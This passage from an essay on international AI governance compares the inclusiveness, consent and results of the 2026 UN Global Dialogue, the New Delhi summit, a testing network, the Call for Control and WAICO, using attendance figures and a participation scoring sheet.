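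Broad participation can also take time. More than 21 months passed between the UN's decision to hold a Global Dialogue and its first session, even though that session wasn't meant to produce a rule. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), which favours the UN process, acknowledges that the inclusiveness behind the UN's legitimacy makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum every state will accept. Argentina, for example, opposed full liability for AI companies.

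A treaty that starts with few countries can later gain wide participation. About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, and every UN member later joined. If the first signatories had waited for every country to agree, the ozone layer would probably have suffered more damage.

### The argument for including everyone

The usual argument for giving everyone a say is that everyone bears the risk. That supports a government's claim to be heard, but it does not mean the government must be present when engineers choose a security standard. The claim is stronger for decisions about how much risk is acceptable, because the people who would benefit from a fast release are often not the ones who would suffer if it went wrong.

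Excluded states can also reject a rule or undercut it. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first and could have expanded their production of ozone-destroying chemicals. They joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund for poorer members. Few low-capacity states could host a large training run, so the equivalent threat in AI is weak for now. They could more easily withhold incident reports or buy from whichever developer has the fewest safeguards.

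The most persuasive argument for inclusion is that outsiders notice harms that insiders miss. Kenya's work on Kiswahili and fraud in the joint tests is an example. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's rights, because a group that wants its rule to work has a selfish reason to let others criticise it.

Small groups have also been less effective than the argument for them suggests. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that 26 countries had backed the Call for Control by late September 2026, but not the United States or China. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA said that the call lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The participants whose views Tanner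 and colleagues summarise doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without cooperation between Washington and Beijing on specific issues. Excluding states such as Barbados doesn't make that cooperation easier.

The size of the group matters less than who is in it and what it decides. A few governments that host frontier developers can reasonably draft urgent duties for those developers. They have a much weaker case for deciding alone what counts as an acceptable risk, which languages a test covers or who receives warnings. Even for urgent duties, they could publish the draft, answer written comments and give states that join later a vote on revisions. A month for comments would delay a rule far less than a full UN negotiation would.

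### What survey experiments say about acceptance

Supporters of both arguments often predict what the public will accept. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg tested such predictions in a survey experiment published in 2019. People sampled from the general population of four countries in different parts of the world read descriptions of international organisations that deal with the economy, climate and security. The descriptions varied in how an organisation made decisions and what it achieved, and both affected how legitimate people thought it was. This counts against both the idea that the public cares only about performance and the idea that a fair process is enough.

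Research on decisions within countries suggests that outcomes matter more than procedure. Also in 2019, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reported survey and field experiments in Sweden. People were more willing to accept a decision when the procedure seemed fair, but getting the outcome they wanted had a much stronger effect. The outcome people want can differ from a good one, however. A rule could reduce the danger to everyone and still disappoint a government that wanted cheap computing power.

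These experiments are only a rough guide to AI rules. They measure citizens' opinions, but officials and ministers decide whether to apply a rule. Participants learn about a procedure from a few sentences, whereas delegates sit through it. None of the experiments involved a rule about frontier models.

They also measure acceptance, and a rule can be accepted without being legitimate. If a favourable description is enough to raise confidence in an organisation, a host can gain support by announcing that many participants attended, even if they had little influence on the rule.

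### The first UN Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the best test so far of how much universal membership adds. Governments promised it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly set it up in 2025 without a vote. It is meant to let governments and others discuss international cooperation and share good practice, but it can't create duties. According to Tanner and colleagues, its current mandate covers only one more session.

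Two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, co-chaired the first Dialogue. They spent about six months collecting views online, in person and in writing. Aneja and Gupta note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Civil society sent more of them than any other group. The co-chairs also asked people how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing forums, which few hosts of AI meetings have done.

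Some of the practical requirements were harder for small ministries to meet. A state that wanted to help chair a thematic discussion had to apply through a minister or another high-level representative, and the United Nations extended the deadline to 28 May, less than six weeks before the session.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It opened with the scientific panel's preliminary report, then covered AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safety and human rights. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

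#### Who came and who could not

Published attendance figures differ widely:

| Source | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Tammsaar, speaking on 8 July | Over 100 | 2,200 |
| Co-chairs' summary, September | 163 | More than 3,000 |
| EJIL: Talk! | Nearly 170 | More than 4,200 |
| EU diplomatic service | More than 170 | Over 4,200 |
| Tanner and colleagues | All 193 UN members | Not given |

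Tammsaar's figures come from the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, and those of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) come from *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. The higher totals may include people who registered but didn't come, or who came for other events that week. The co-chairs' figure is the best to use because they ran the meeting and had two months to check it. CADE adds that more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations took part, according to the summary.

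On that figure, 163 of 193 members (84%) sent a delegation. No published list seems to identify the 30 or so that did not. Tammsaar acknowledged criticism that the Dialogue could not accommodate every member state, and said there had been efforts to pay for those unable to travel. He didn't say how many governments had asked for money or received it. López said other groups were missing too, including indigenous peoples, women's groups and environmental groups, partly because of language barriers.

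Accounts of the American role also conflict. Aneja and Gupta write that the United States was absent, whereas Tanner and colleagues name the White House adviser who spoke for it. Tanner and colleagues are probably right, since their account is more specific, but the disagreement may only be about whether having one adviser speak counts as taking part.

#### Criticism and result

Several civil society organisations said at the Global Network Initiative's meeting in Geneva that they had been given no chance to engage, and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Participants also wanted to know how consultation organisers chose contributors and used their submissions. Without that information, a ministry can't tell whether the organisers disagreed with its submission or never read it.

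Aneja and Gupta criticise the Dialogue's substance, arguing that it gave little attention to military AI and domestic surveillance and seldom identified which companies or governments were responsible for the harms under discussion. They also think it treated wider access to AI as good in itself and left out the question of who would profit. Many poor countries' governments asked for that access, so this last point is partly a criticism of what those governments wanted.

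Others were more positive. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which more than one participant saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance.

On 8 September the co-chairs published an 18-page summary that included the four broad areas of agreement, none of which covered testing or incident reporting. No government had to sign it. The Center on International Cooperation expects the next co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to work towards common understandings on priority areas. According to EJIL: Talk!, the subject most likely to produce commitments is access to AI and the capacity to govern it. Such commitments would benefit many of the governments that attended, but could leave frontier safety to other forums.

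### A scoring sheet for participation

A single attendance figure doesn't show most of this, so it helps to score each stage separately. The sheet below uses the about 75 low-income and lower-middle-income countries as a rough stand-in for low-capacity states. This group excludes some small islands with higher incomes and includes India, which has plenty of capacity.

| Line | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
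|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Any state could take part before the text was final | Only some could, or others could only sign afterwards | Closed to nearly all |
| Attendance | More than half of these states | Several | One or none |
| Staffing | Most had people who could follow the whole process | Some did | None did |
| Proposals made | Several states, on record | One state | None |
| Proposals adopted | A specific proposal in the final text or method | Only a weaker version, or one that others also wanted | None |
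| Power to refuse | One such state could block the text | It could only withhold its own name | The text went ahead without asking for its agreement |

The scores for five AI processes are judgements, and another reader could reasonably score some of them a point higher or lower. "Missing" means that the question can't be answered from public accounts of the process.

| Line | UN Dialogue | New Delhi summit | Testing network | Call for Control | WAICO |
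|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Attendance | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Staffing | Missing | Missing | 1 | Missing | Missing |
| Proposals made | 2 | Missing | 1 | Missing | Missing |
| Proposals adopted | 1 | Missing | 2 | Missing | Missing |
| Power to refuse | 0 | 1 | Missing | 1 | 1 |
| Known points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Possible range | 7–9 | 3–9 | 4–6 | 2–8 | 4–10 |

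The Dialogue gets full marks for attendance even in the worst case, where all 30 absent states were among the 75, because the other 45 (60%) still came. It gets no marks for power to refuse, because the co-chairs wrote the summary themselves and no state could keep its name off it. That did little harm here, since the summary creates no duties.

New Delhi's attendance score is based on the endorsements, which came from a group that included 11 of Africa's 54 countries. Governments took part in the preparations, but the public record doesn't show which of them proposed what. The network's points all come from Kenya, which has a permanent team and got its own fraud tasks into a joint test. Kenya's success is little evidence of how well the network serves the dozens of countries that can't join.

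The President of the Republic of Finland published the Call for Control with the wording already fixed and invited other leaders to endorse it, so later signatories could join but not change the text. Of the 75, only Kenya was among the 20 countries at the launch. Perspektif counted a total of 26 countries four days later, which could raise the attendance score if several of the newcomers are poor.

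WAICO's full score for invitation depends on a Chinese official's statement that any willing government could join. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said WAICO had few African members, while AsiaOne reported ten. Both descriptions can be fair, because ten is a third of the signatories but less than a fifth of African countries. The score for refusal covers only the founding agreement. Later decisions will depend on voting rules that news reports of the signing don't describe.

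#### How the ranking changes

The five processes rank in a different order under each standard. The table measures consent by the number of governments that endorsed the text, which is the simplest measure. It compares procedure using the known points above, and results by what each process has done or required on safety.

| Process | Consent | Procedure | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue | 5th (no signatures) | 1st | 3rd equal |
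| New Delhi summit | 1st (more than 90) | 4th | 3rd equal |
| Testing network | 4th (10 members) | 2nd equal | 1st (three joint tests) |
| Call for Control | 3rd (26 by late September) | 5th | 2nd (firm demands, no duties) |
| WAICO | 2nd (29) | 2nd equal | 3rd equal |

The UN Dialogue ranks first on procedure because almost everyone could speak, but last on consent because nobody had to agree to anything. New Delhi has the most signatures, probably in part because signing required little. The network leads on results, though nobody has shown that its tests prevented any harm. WAICO is too new to judge fairly on results.

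Changing the weights within the procedure score matters less. If adopted proposals count double, the Dialogue still leads the network, eight points to six. The network moves ahead only if adopted proposals get almost all the weight.

The missing scores matter more, because WAICO could have as many as ten points and New Delhi nine. Either might match or beat the UN Dialogue if its poor members had good teams and rewrote the text. It is therefore reasonable, but not certain, that the Dialogue is the fairest of the five processes.

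Hosts could easily publish most of the missing information. The Swiss organisers of the 2027 summit could release the number of officials each government sent, excluding guests and security staff, every written proposal, and each draft of the declaration. A ministry that wants to judge the summit for itself can ask for these before it agrees to attend. If the host refuses, the ministry can at least publish its own proposals with their dates.
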